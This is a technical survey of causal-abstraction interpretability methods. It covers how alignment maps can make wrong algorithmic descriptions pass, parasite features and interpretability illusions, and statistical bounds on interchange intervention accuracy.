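Because a proof that a map exists does not show that anyone can find it, Sutter, Minder and colleagues repeated the original DAS experiment on pairs of objects, using increasingly flexible maps. Their networks had three layers of 16 units and answered over 99% of inputs correctly. They tested three algorithms as descriptions of the networks: one checks both pairs, one checks only the left pair before working out the answer, and one just copies the first object.

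The simplest maps selected individual neurons, and the next simplest were rotations. The most flexible were reversible neural networks, which can learn complicated non-linear transformations. The researchers trained the maps on 1.28 million swaps and tested them on 10,000 others.

With rotations as the map, the IIA for the first two descriptions fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original experiment. This drop might suggest that the network handles these variables in its earlier layers. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, the IIA was close to 100% in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were handled. Flexible maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

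The third description stayed near chance (50%) with every kind of map. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, the reversible network fitted more than 99% of them, but when trained on the full set, it fitted no more than 55%. The map that the theorem guarantees was probably too complex for it. Geiger and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that the required maps are hard to learn, but this is true only of the third description.

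In another experiment, the researchers knew which algorithm was right because they had trained the networks to use it. Let *A*, *B* and *C* each state whether a pair of objects matches. The formulas "(*A* and *B*) or (*B* and *C*)" and "*B* and (*A* or *C*)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. With rotations, the formula the network had been trained to use scored about 100%. The other formula scored about 75% in networks trained on the first formula and about 65% in networks trained on the second. With non-linear maps, both formulas scored at or near 100% in both kinds of network.

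The most striking results come from Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, indirect object identification, a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then has Kristi give something away. The model has to name Juana as the recipient. The description has a single yes/no variable, whether the giver is the person named first, and its answer is the person who isn't the giver.

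Only the two larger models learned this task, but the researchers found good alignments for all four. With random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100%. A network with random weights has not learned to identify who received the mango, so the alignment map must have supplied the correct names.

Simpler maps are enough later in training. The largest model began to acquire the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model, roughly following the model's own accuracy. This suggests that training puts the variable into a form that is easy to read and change. The researchers find that interpretation intuitive but say they cannot justify it formally.

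Researchers who use causal abstraction face the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but if they allow any map, every algorithm passes. Causal abstraction provides no rule for choosing a limit between these extremes.

### A rock that runs every program

Philosophers encountered a similar problem decades earlier. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system runs every finite automaton, an abstract machine that steps through a fixed set of states. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) gives a version of this claim for automata without input or output.

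Suppose a program alternates between states A and B for four steps. Over four seconds, the atoms in a rock pass through four different arrangements. If we define A as "the first or third arrangement" and B as "the second or fourth", the rock has run the program. John Searle similarly claimed that any sufficiently complex object can be described as running any program.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes a natural reply, that the rock would have to match the program in more than a single run. It would also have to match what the program would have done if its state had been different. David Chalmers strengthened this requirement by dividing the program's state into parts and requiring parts of the physical system to stand in the same causal relations. Causal abstraction involves much the same requirement, since it tests what happens after interventions.

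However, this reply fails if we can define the physical states however we like, because we can then find a mapping that also covers the hypothetical runs. Geiger and colleagues see the theorem about networks as an even stronger version of the triviality argument. A network matched in this way responds correctly to every swap, but it need not work anything like the algorithm.

### What makes a mapping legitimate?

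Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion in a limited sense. They define implementation relative to a class of allowed translations, and they accept that a network implements an algorithm even when that class is unrestricted, because anyone who has the translation can control the network and make it respond as the algorithm would. In the circuit that never checks the second pair, however, much of this control comes from the person applying the translation, who has to do the comparison that the circuit leaves out.

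They deny that every true claim of implementation explains something. A good explanation should help to predict behaviour not yet observed. If a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by checking each pair, we would expect the child to cope with arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. This prediction is reliable only if the new objects lead to the same internal states as the old ones. There is little reason to expect the same states if the mapping is foreign to how the system works. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task.

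This is a sensible account of what a mapping is for, but it does not specify which class of mappings to allow. Geiger and colleagues expect the right class to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task. Researchers still need a rule they can apply before they see the results, and there are several candidates.

One option is to allow only linear maps. The theorem's proof no longer works under this rule, and rotations did identify the right formula in the networks whose algorithm was known. But some networks store variables non-linearly. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that a vector's direction stored the symbol while its length stored the symbol's position. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. *Parasite Features*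 (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear maps can also fit spurious features.

Penalising complicated maps would allow some non-linearity while excluding a table of answers, but it is hard to decide how large the penalty should be. If a rotation gives an IIA of 85% and a four-layer map gives 99%, someone has to decide whether 14 points justify the extra layers. Researchers who train probes had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and they never settled it. A penalty also does little about the circuit for comparing pairs, because its misleading map consists of a single comparison. A penalty large enough to exclude that map would also exclude many that aren't misleading.

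Testing on held-out inputs is more promising, because the theorem does not guarantee that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. The result depends on how different the new inputs are. The random Pythia models scored 100% on new sentences that reused names from the training set. When the researchers used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer find an alignment for the random 410-million-parameter model. The trained model still scored 100% with a non-linear map and reasonably high with a rotation.

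Even this test would not necessarily expose the circuit for comparing pairs. The circuit's map works on any input for which the circuit computes both stored values correctly, including inputs with objects nobody has tried. To expose the circuit, a researcher would need an input on which the unused value is wrong and the final answer is right.

If a class of maps scores 100% on a network with random weights, then a score of 100% on a trained network is no evidence for the description. The eight-layer maps fail this random-network baseline on the original Pythia test. But the baseline does not show which of two algorithms a trained network uses. To find that out, it is better to train networks on known algorithms, as in the experiment with the two formulas, and to accept only the classes of maps that rule out the wrong algorithm. It remains an assumption that a class that works on these networks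 also works on a language model.

### Choosing the map before the model

Molecular modellers mostly avoid this problem by choosing the state map first. Venturin and Clementi first assigned one bead to each amino acid in chignolin, then fitted a potential to the beads. If the potential is poor, the model gives the wrong distribution of bead positions, and the modeller cannot hide the error by redefining the beads.

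If the map could be chosen freely, the condition for equilibrium would be as empty as unrestricted causal abstraction. A sufficiently flexible change of coordinates can turn any smooth probability distribution into any other with the same number of variables, so any potential, however bad, would be exactly right under some definition of "bead position". Putnam's argument relies on the same freedom, since it relabels physical states after the fact, as *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out.

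The equivalent rule for networks would be to fix the alignment map without using the predictions of the description being tested. This rules out the theorem's map, which has those predictions built in, and the reversible networks, which learn from them. The description of the circuit for comparing pairs also fails if the analyst has to use the circuit's own two values as coordinates, because overwriting the first value has no effect on the output.

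Such a strict rule would also exclude DAS, because DAS trains its rotation on the description's predictions. Individual neurons and sparse autoencoder features would still qualify, but both scored lower than DAS on every variable in the benchmark results for Llama-3.1. DAS may have scored higher partly because it found structure that only a rotation can find and partly because it was fitted to the predictions.

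Under a less strict rule, researchers could use the predictions for one set of inputs to search for the map, then freeze it and test it on inputs of a different kind, or on a different task that should use the same variable. Chemists do something similar when they take a potential fitted at 320 kelvin and run it at 400 kelvin.

A map fixed in advance can still be a bad one. Görlich and Zavadlav represented each hexane molecule by two beads before training, but during the simulation the beads left their original pairs and formed new ones. Likewise, when a description of a network fails under a fixed map, the problem may be the description or the map.

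## Can a wrong description pass when the alignment map is simple?

The theorem that matches any algorithm to any network relies on elaborate alignment maps, but a wrong description can also pass with a linear map. A linear map can combine a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output, producing a variable that the network never uses. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature and report finding examples in ordinary language models.

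### A neuron that does nothing

Their thought experiment starts with a language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, and give it no outgoing connections. The neuron therefore has no influence on the verb, and the new model produces exactly the same text as the old one.

A linear map can support the false description that gender decides the verb, with "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman". Suppose the layer holds just two numbers. One is the inert neuron's value, *g*. The other, *n*, is −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones, and the model writes "are" when *n* is positive. Both phrases then give *n* = −1, but *g* is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman".

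Suppose the alignment map uses the coordinates *g* and *n* − *g*. "The man" becomes (−1, 0) and "the woman" becomes (1, −2). Replacing the first coordinate of "the man" with that of "the woman" swaps in her gender and gives (1, 0). In the original coordinates, this is *g* = 1 and *n* = 1, so the model writes "are", as the false description predicts. The neuron is still inert. The verb changes because the swap holds *n* − *g* fixed, so raising *g* by 2 also raises *n* by 2.

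If we copy both coordinates instead of one, *n* stays at −1 and the model outputs "is". The effect depends on copying only part of what differs between the two sentences.

### When a linear map can join two directions

Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists under fairly general conditions. The conditions are that one direction separates the inputs into two classes, and that pushing activations far enough along another, the steering direction, changes the output. The map converts any difference along the separating direction into a multiple of that difference along the steering direction.

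The multiple must be large enough that a swap between classes moves even the most distant activation past the threshold where the output changes, but small enough that a swap within a class, which should change nothing, never moves an activation past a threshold. Both conditions can hold if the gap between the activations and the thresholds is large enough compared with the spread within each class.

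Suppose the thresholds lie at 0.5 and −0.5 along the steering direction. The activations lie at most 1 from the centre and at least 0.2 from either threshold, and the classes are 2 apart. The multiple must then exceed (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. If inputs within a class differ by at most 0.1, the multiple must also stay below 0.2/0.1 = 2, which leaves the range from 0.75 to 2. If they differ by up to 0.4, the upper limit falls to 0.5, which is below the lower limit of 0.75, so the construction fails.

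These conditions can hold whether or not the network uses the two directions together. The proof requires the description to be right about undisturbed inputs, because swapping an input with itself changes nothing. The gender description fails here, since the model also writes "is" after "the woman". Parasites are more dangerous when a description already predicts the outputs correctly.

A rotation cannot amplify differences, so it needs a stronger signal. In the example, the classes would have to be more than 3 apart, and there is a separate limit on the spread. Parasites are therefore less likely with rotations, but still possible.

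### Gender and verbs, carries and sums

Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation in their experiments. Each map rotates the activations and then applies a linear transformation to two of the coordinates.

The first experiment was an attempt to make gender control the verb in Pythia-1b, a language model that handles both gender and number correctly. All the subjects were singular. After training on 400 pairs of sentences, maps slightly more flexible than rotations had strong effects on 50 new pairs at many layers, while pure rotations had weaker and less consistent effects. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best of the more flexible maps multiplied the odds of the predicted verb by about 17 on average, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the two kinds of map did about equally well, possibly because rotations find parasites there too.

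Gender is an implausible explanation for whether a verb is plural, but Mueller and colleagues had proposed the carry in two-digit addition as a plausible variable in their benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but rotations had failed to isolate a carry. The new maps appeared to succeed, since swapping in a different carry usually changed the answer by 10, as it should.

Three further results suggest that the model does not actually use this carry. Sutter and colleagues refitted the map so that the same swap would change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Each version worked at least 96.6% of the time. A carry should not change an answer by 7, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses one.

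They also removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12% on average. If all pairs of final digits are equally likely, 45% of sums involve a carry, so a model that lost its only record of the carry should do far worse. The result is not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

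The third piece of evidence is geometric. The researchers moved prompts to points all over the two-dimensional subspace and recorded how the answer changed at each point. Sums with and without a carry formed two separate clusters, but both lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when the researchers moved a prompt at right angles to the line between the clusters. Moving a sum from one cluster to the other should therefore leave its answer unchanged, just as copying both coordinates does in the thought experiment.

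As a control, they fitted the same kind of map to real subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b. Prompts with singular subjects already lay in the region where the model produces singular verbs, and likewise for plurals. The direction that separated the inputs also changed the output. A linear change of coordinates can alter the angle between two directions, so the angle means little by itself, but it does not alter whether prompts already lie in the region for their own output.

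None of this proves that Llama adds without a carry, because it might store the carry non-linearly. There is also no general test for whether two directions are unrelated. Sutter and colleagues offer two signs that they are: the directions concern unrelated concepts, or they do not interact in the network's computation. The judgement is based on what we know about English in the gender experiment and on the further tests for the carry.

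### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a similar failure. Their example is a network that copies a number *x* from input to output. Its three hidden units hold

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*,

and its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. The network ignores *h*₁, and *h*₂ is dormant, which means that it could affect the output but never varies on real inputs. Only *h*₃ carries the number.

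With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, copying *h*₃ from source to base changes the output to 5. Swapping along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ has the same effect, since it changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap uses the difference in the ignored unit *h*₁ to activate the dormant unit *h*₂, which then changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

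They found a larger example in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task of naming which of two people receives something. Earlier work had found that one block of neurons in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to this task. The block's 3,072 hidden units affect the rest of the network only through 768 weighted sums, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS) still found a direction in the block that seemed to store which name came first.

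The table compares it with a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. A reduction above 100% means the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one on average after the swap, as intended.

| What the swap moved | Reduction in preference for the right name | Swaps that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
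| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Later layers as a whole ignore nothing in the residual stream, so "ignored" there means ignored by the three main components that copy the recipient's name. The residual-stream direction passes every test, but the block's direction loses most of its effect without its ignored part. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They expect such illusions in any similar block between two components that pass information through the residual stream.

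Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that a correct direction also fails the test when the part that later layers ignore is removed. In the three-unit network, part of the direction for *h*₃ has no effect on the output, because raising *h*₃ by 2 and lowering *h*₂ by 1 cancel out. Without that part, a swap along *h*₃ has only 20% of its full effect, changing the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. Real activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction may well include some of that variation.

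Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. They see an interchange intervention accuracy of about 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a task, so a component that shifts the preference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu and colleagues reply that, by this measure, a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%.

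In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL give the wrong city for a landmark by changing its activations along a single direction. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it would match the uninteresting description "return the source's answer".

The removal test can reject a good direction, as Wu and colleagues argue. But the results for the whole block and for random weights don't depend on that test, and they make it doubtful that this block performs this function. The block might contain two parts that both encode the names' order and cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the illusion doesn't depend on what the block has learned. They also acknowledge that in the three-unit network, different coordinates would make the "illusory" direction look like the real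 one. Their argument about GPT-2 therefore depends on the assumption that the model's blocks are meaningful units.

According to Sutter and colleagues, these illusions are a special case of parasite features. A parasite can use a direction that the network needs for something else, and its steering direction can be active on ordinary inputs. Removing the parts that later layers ignore would therefore not expose every parasite.

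### States the network never reaches by itself

A dormant direction becomes active only when an intervention puts the network into an unusual state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions routinely produce such states. Suppose a layer has two activations, and its natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the circle, though both original points are on its edge. With enough swaps, some states will fall outside the natural range for almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

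The researchers also found such states, which they call divergent representations, with three common methods, including a version of DAS applied to a language model with 7 billion parameters. Divergence can be harmless. For example, if later layers respond only to whether a value is positive or negative, an unusual positive value has the same effect as an ordinary one. But whether it is harmless depends on the claim being tested, because a change that doesn't affect the final output of the later layers can still matter to a claim about one of the steps inside them.

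A more worrying case is a swap that gives the predicted output by a route the network never normally uses. In an example by Grant and colleagues, a layer has four activations, and the network recognises class A if any of three units in the next layer becomes active. A common way to turn a class B input into class A is to add the average difference between the classes:

| | Activations | Active unit |
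|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Unit 1 |
| Class A, second input | (0, 1, 1, 0) | Unit 2 |
| Class B, first input | (0, 0, 1, 0) | None |
| Class B, second input | (0, 0, 1, 1) | None |
| Class B, first input, plus the average difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | Unit 3 |

The network classifies the altered input as class A, but unit 3 is never active on a real input, so this result doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A. It only seems to confirm that the average difference encodes the class.

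Such a change can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context variable and a third class, C. Unaltered inputs never lead to class C when the context variable is below 1. The altered input still counts as class A when the variable is below 0.75 but becomes class C above that, so a researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss the problem.

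To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues trained alignment maps to keep swapped activations close to natural activations with the same variable values. On artificial data, this cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange intervention accuracy stayed above 99%. The maps also worked better on classes outside their training data. Across 30 runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes. These results come from simple artificial tasks, and Grant and colleagues caution that lower divergence does not rule out an active hidden route.

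Divergent states raise a version of the transferability problem, in which a coarse-grained molecular model fails outside the conditions it was fitted under. However, when chignolin's temperature changes, the atomistic simulation is still a sound reference because the same energy function applies.

A swap can put a neural network into a state that no input produces. Training adjusted the weights only for states that the training inputs produced, so both agreement and disagreement between the description and the network are hard to interpret there. If they disagree, the description may be wrong about how the network normally works, or the network may be doing something arbitrary in that state.

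Parasites need not involve unusual states. In the thought experiment, the swap gives *g* = 1 and *n* = 1, the same state that "the women" would produce. Comparing swapped activations with natural ones would not reveal a problem unless the comparison was limited to singular subjects.

### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation may pass even if every swap uses natural states. As Sutter and colleagues recount, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that causal abstraction is non-identifiable, meaning that the evidence does not single out one alignment. The evidence may also fail to settle which parts of a network matter, what those parts compute, and which algorithm the whole network runs.

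The possibilities multiply quickly even in a small network. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Its four hidden units compute "*a* or *b*", "*a* and *b*", "*a* but not *b*" and "*b* but not *a*". The network subtracts "*a* and *b*" from the sum of the other three units and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5.

There are 16 ways to keep some of these units and set the others to zero. Six of them leave every output correct, so there are six working circuits. Two of these have no unit to spare, and they suggest different algorithms:

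- "*a* or *b*" and "*a* and *b*" suggest that the network checks whether at least one input is 1, then rules out the case where both are.
- "*a* but not *b*" and "*b* but not *a*" suggest that it looks for each of the two successful cases separately.

Both algorithms fail interchange interventions on the full network. If we copy the values of either pair of units from a run on (0, 0) into a run on (1, 0), the output should become 0, but the other pair keeps it at 1. The network computes the answer twice, and a researcher who stopped after finding one working circuit would miss this.

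Interventions do not always settle where a variable is, however. In Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network, let (*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃) be a direction of length 1. A swap along it moves the input perfectly whenever

(*v*₁ + *v*₃)(2*v*₂ + *v*₃) = 1.

The direction for *h*₃, the illusory direction, and infinitely many others satisfy this equation. All of them have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

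Non-identifiability and parasitism are separate problems, since an alignment could be the only one that passes and still be a parasite. But parasites also increase the number of alignments that pass, because many pairs of unrelated directions can meet the theorem's conditions.

### Two inputs that always agree

A description can name the wrong cause even when the state map only copies values. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model with inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂. An internal variable *x*₃ copies *x*₁, and the output copies *x*₃. The input *x*₂ has no effect on the output, but the only inputs considered are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal.

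The description is a chain in which an input determines an intermediate variable, which determines the output. Suppose the state map takes the chain's input from *x*₂ and its intermediate variable from *x*₃. The description gives the right values on both allowed inputs, and it predicts the right output when we set the intermediate variable to 0 or 1. It therefore passes, although it identifies the wrong input as the cause. On the disallowed input (1, 0), it would predict 0, while the model outputs 1.

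According to the post, agreement between the two inputs is not enough to make the description valid, because mechanistic interpretability aims to learn how a model works, partly in order to predict its outputs on new inputs. This description gets the mechanism wrong even on the inputs where its predictions are right.

A commenter points out that any causal account needs assumptions about the inputs. For any description that passes on a finite set of inputs, one can construct another model that behaves the same on that set but differently on an additional input. The author agrees but says the main point is the quality of the explanation, not whether it generalises. Another commenter would allow explanations that hold only for a narrow range of inputs, provided they state the condition, here *x*₁ = *x*₂. The author accepts that stating the condition would make the predictions correct, but not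 that it would make the explanation good.

The puzzle depends on intervening only on the intermediate variable. If we also set the chain's input to 1 by changing *x*₂ alone, starting from (0, 0), the description predicts an output of 1, but the model still outputs 0. This tests the input (0, 1), which the puzzle excludes. It is therefore honest to state the condition, but doing so does not reveal the cause, as separating the two inputs does.

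### Which checks catch which failures

Testing on new examples of the same kind would not catch most of these errors. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions for GPT-2 small on new names, objects and sentence templates. Sutter and colleagues also trained a map that made a review's subject (food or entertainment) control whether Llama called the review positive or negative. The map still worked on words absent from its training data.

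Other checks are more useful, but each has a blind spot:

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole subspace or component, not just one direction | Illusions and parasites, whose effect should disappear | Whether a component is unused or has parts that cancel |
| Remove the subspace and repeat the task | Variables that the network does not need | Real variables for which other components compensate |
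| Fit the same kind of map to an absurd effect or to random weights | Searches that succeed whatever the network does | Which of two sensible descriptions is right |
| Plot where prompts lie relative to the regions for each output | Separating and steering directions that differ | Structure outside the few dimensions plotted |
| Compare swapped activations with natural ones | Divergent states | Parasites that land on natural states |
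| Repeat the swaps in other contexts | Changes that were dormant in the original test | Contexts that nobody tries |
| Use inputs on which correlated variables differ | A wrongly named cause | Variables that no available input separates |
| Test rival algorithms and locations | Non-identifiability | Rivals that nobody proposes |

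## What can a finite set of tests guarantee?

Every measurement of interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) uses a limited number of swaps, and what those swaps guarantee about untried cases depends on whether the claim is about the average case or the worst case. An average-case guarantee concerns inputs and interventions drawn at random in a stated way, for example "with 95% confidence, the description is right about at least 98% of such swaps". A worst-case guarantee covers every input and intervention in a stated set, so a single exception makes it false. Random testing can establish an average-case guarantee with relatively few swaps for a network of any size. A worst-case guarantee requires running every case or knowing something about the network that connects the untested cases to the tested ones.

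### How many trials an average needs

Estimating an IIA is like polling voters. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of *n* independent scores between 0 and 1 lies within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ if

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), estimating an IIA to within 0.1 takes 185 trials, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 18,450. The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs.

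Suppose that 10,000 trials produce no failure at all. If the true failure rate were 0.03%, a run of 10,000 successes would have a probability of 0.9997^10,000, or about 5%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.03%. (Hoeffding's inequality allows for any pattern of scores, so it would only put the rate below 1.2%.)

Success in random trials is almost no evidence that a description is right about a particular rare input. If a description is wrong about exactly one of the adder's million pairs of base and source inputs, 10,000 random trials have a 1% chance of including that pair. Testing every pair would find the error, but nobody can do that for a language model. A failure that is rare in the test may be common in use, or someone may search for it on purpose.

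### Declaring what the average is over

Certified Interventional Fidelity (Asiaee, 2026) is a set of statistical tools for reporting such averages. The researcher first declares a target: a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1. For IIA, each trial scores 1 or 0. The certificate is a confidence statement about the average score over those two distributions.

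The formula above applies when the researcher fixes the number of trials in advance. But researchers often check the score during testing and stop when it is good enough. Each check is another chance to stop on a lucky streak, so the probability of a false claim rises above 5%.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval after every trial, and with 95% probability all of the intervals contain the true average, so the researcher can stop at any time. The simplest version divides the permitted probability of error, δ, among all possible stopping points. The stopping point after *n* trials gets 6δ/(π²*n*²), and these shares add up to δ. After 10,000 trials, the interval is ±0.034, compared with ±0.014 for a sample size fixed in advance. Narrowing the confidence sequence's interval to ±0.01 takes about 139,000 trials.

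A better version uses the fact that scores hardly vary when a description is nearly always right. To test whether the failure rate could be 10%, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets before each trial that it will succeed. The odds make the game fair if the failure rate really is 10%. In a fair game, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%, so if it does, we can reject a failure rate of 10%. At the largest bet that Asiaee allows, each success multiplies the money by 1.05, so 62 successes in a row are enough. In the experiments, a description that never failed received a certificate of at least 90% after 64 trials, compared with 889 for the simpler sequence.

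Researchers may also want to concentrate on swaps that look likely to fail. This biases the average failure rate, but they can correct it by weighting each trial. Suppose 1% of swaps belong to a rare kind that always fails, and the rest never fail. If a researcher draws 70% of trials from the declared distribution and 30% from the rare kind, 30.7% of all trials fail. Giving each rare trial a weight of 0.01/0.307 brings the estimate back to 1%.

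In Asiaee's comparison, a search that learned from earlier failures needed more trials than plain random sampling. To show that a description with an IIA of about 55% was below 70%, the search needed a median of 118 trials and random sampling needed 88. To certify a good description, the search needed a median of 3,800 trials and random sampling needed 1,217. Each method was run only five times, so the first difference may be due to chance.

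Testing many candidates can also lead to false claims. If 100 candidates each get a 95% confidence interval, about five of the intervals could miss the true value, and the best-looking candidate may look best because of such an error. The standard remedy is to divide δ by the number of candidates. For 100 candidates, Hoeffding's formula then requires about 41,500 trials per candidate for a precision of ±0.01, up from about 18,450.

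### The same description at 69% and 99%

Asiaee applied these tools to a network that classifies handwritten digits from the standard MNIST image collection. Each description was a smaller version of the network that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. In each trial, every kept unit had a fixed probability of taking the value it has on another image. The trial counted as a success if the network and the smaller version then chose the same digit.

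| Units kept | What happened to the others | IIA with swap probability 0.5 | IIA with swap probability 0.1 | Trials to certify 90% with swap probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 with the most variable activations | Replaced by their averages | 36% | 63% | Not certified |
| 128 with the most variable activations | Replaced by their averages | 49% | 92% | 4,725 |
| 256 with the most variable activations | Replaced by their averages | 69% | 99% | 64 |
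| 64 | Replaced by weighted sums of kept units | 46% | 93% | 1,813 |
| 128 | Replaced by weighted sums of kept units | 48% | 96% | 131 |
| 256 | Replaced by weighted sums of kept units | 56% | 98% | 93 |

No description came near 90% with a swap probability of 0.5, but most passed with a probability of 0.1, even though the network and the descriptions were the same. When 256 units remain, a probability of 0.5 swaps about 128 of them, which leaves an equal mixture of two images, while a probability of 0.1 swaps about 26. As the probability approaches zero, the test becomes a comparison of undisturbed outputs, which even a description with the wrong mechanism can pass.

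The measured fidelity also depends on the choice of score. With a swap probability of 0.5, one description had a fidelity of 67% when the score compared only the chosen digits and 58% when it compared the full probability distributions over digits. The confidence intervals did not overlap. At swap probabilities up to 0.2, the two scores were too close to tell apart.

The second experiment tested indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where the model has to name the recipient. Asiaee took sets of 3 to 13 attention heads, the components that move information between words, and copied their activations from a run on a normal prompt into a run on a corrupted one. The score was the share of the normal preference for the right name that the copying restored, clipped to the range 0 to 1. Copying all 13 heads restored 97.2% on average, and 102 trials were enough to certify at least 90%. Copying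 only the three most important heads restored 96.4%, and certifying at least 90% took 110 trials.

These certificates are easy to obtain, but the three-head and thirteen-head explanations get nearly the same one. Counting negative values as 0 also hides how bad the worst cases are, because a prompt on which the copied activations make the model much worse counts the same as one on which they have no effect.

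Asiaee acknowledges that Certified Interventional Fidelity solves the problem of estimating a score but does not settle whether the score captures the right causal structure. A parasite feature that passes 99% of swaps would receive the same certificate as a variable that the network really uses. Certification in Freeborn's sense requires invariance under a range of changes fixed by a theory, and no number of trials from one distribution can establish that.

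### A guarantee from the margin

One way to learn about untested cases is to measure how far a network's top answer leads the runner-up. A classifier gives each possible answer a number, called a logit, and picks the answer with the highest logit. If every logit of the description is within ε of the network's, the top answer's logit can be at most ε lower in the description, and any other answer's logit at most ε higher. The description therefore picks the same answer as the network whenever the network's lead is more than 2ε.

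Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, turns this observation into a bound on IIA. Let *D*₂ be the average squared difference between the two sets of logits after a swap, added up over all answers. Let *M*(*t*) be the share of swaps after which the network's lead is *t* or less. The two models can only disagree if the lead is at most 2ε or some logit is off by more than ε, and the second happens in at most a share *D*₂/ε² of cases. So for every ε above 0,

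IIA ≥ 1 − *M*(2ε) − *D*₂/ε².

If the lead is always at least γ, this becomes

IIA ≥ 1 − 4*D*₂/γ².

With *D*₂ = 0.1 and a lead of at least 4, for example, the guaranteed IIA is 97.5%.

The bound fails near decision boundaries, where the network's top two logits are nearly equal. If they are 5.00 and 4.99, an error of 0.01 in each can reverse their order. A small ε keeps such cases out of *M*(2ε) but makes *D*₂/ε² large.

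Suppose the leads are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and *D*₂ is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. The best choice of ε is then 0.46, which guarantees an IIA of at least 1 − 0.093 − 0.046, or 86%. Cutting the failure rate the bound allows by a factor of 10 would require cutting *D*₂ by a factor of 1,000. The bound is also loose. If no logit were off by more than 0.1, the two models could disagree only when the lead is at most 0.2, which is 2% of cases.

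The result is still an average over swaps, and Asiaee's experiments measure *D*₂ only on a sample. A worst-case guarantee would require a proven limit on the logit error for every swap and a proven minimum lead.

The method does avoid the problem of alignment maps that supply a missing computation. Its state map reads the kept units and its intervention map overwrites them, so neither map is fitted to the description's predictions. Scores under these fixed maps are modest. On a small network for classifying photographs, with swap probability 0.5, the best method reached an IIA of 86% when it kept three quarters of the units in the last hidden layer and 48% when it kept a quarter. On a larger network with 100 classes, the figures were 63% and 16%.

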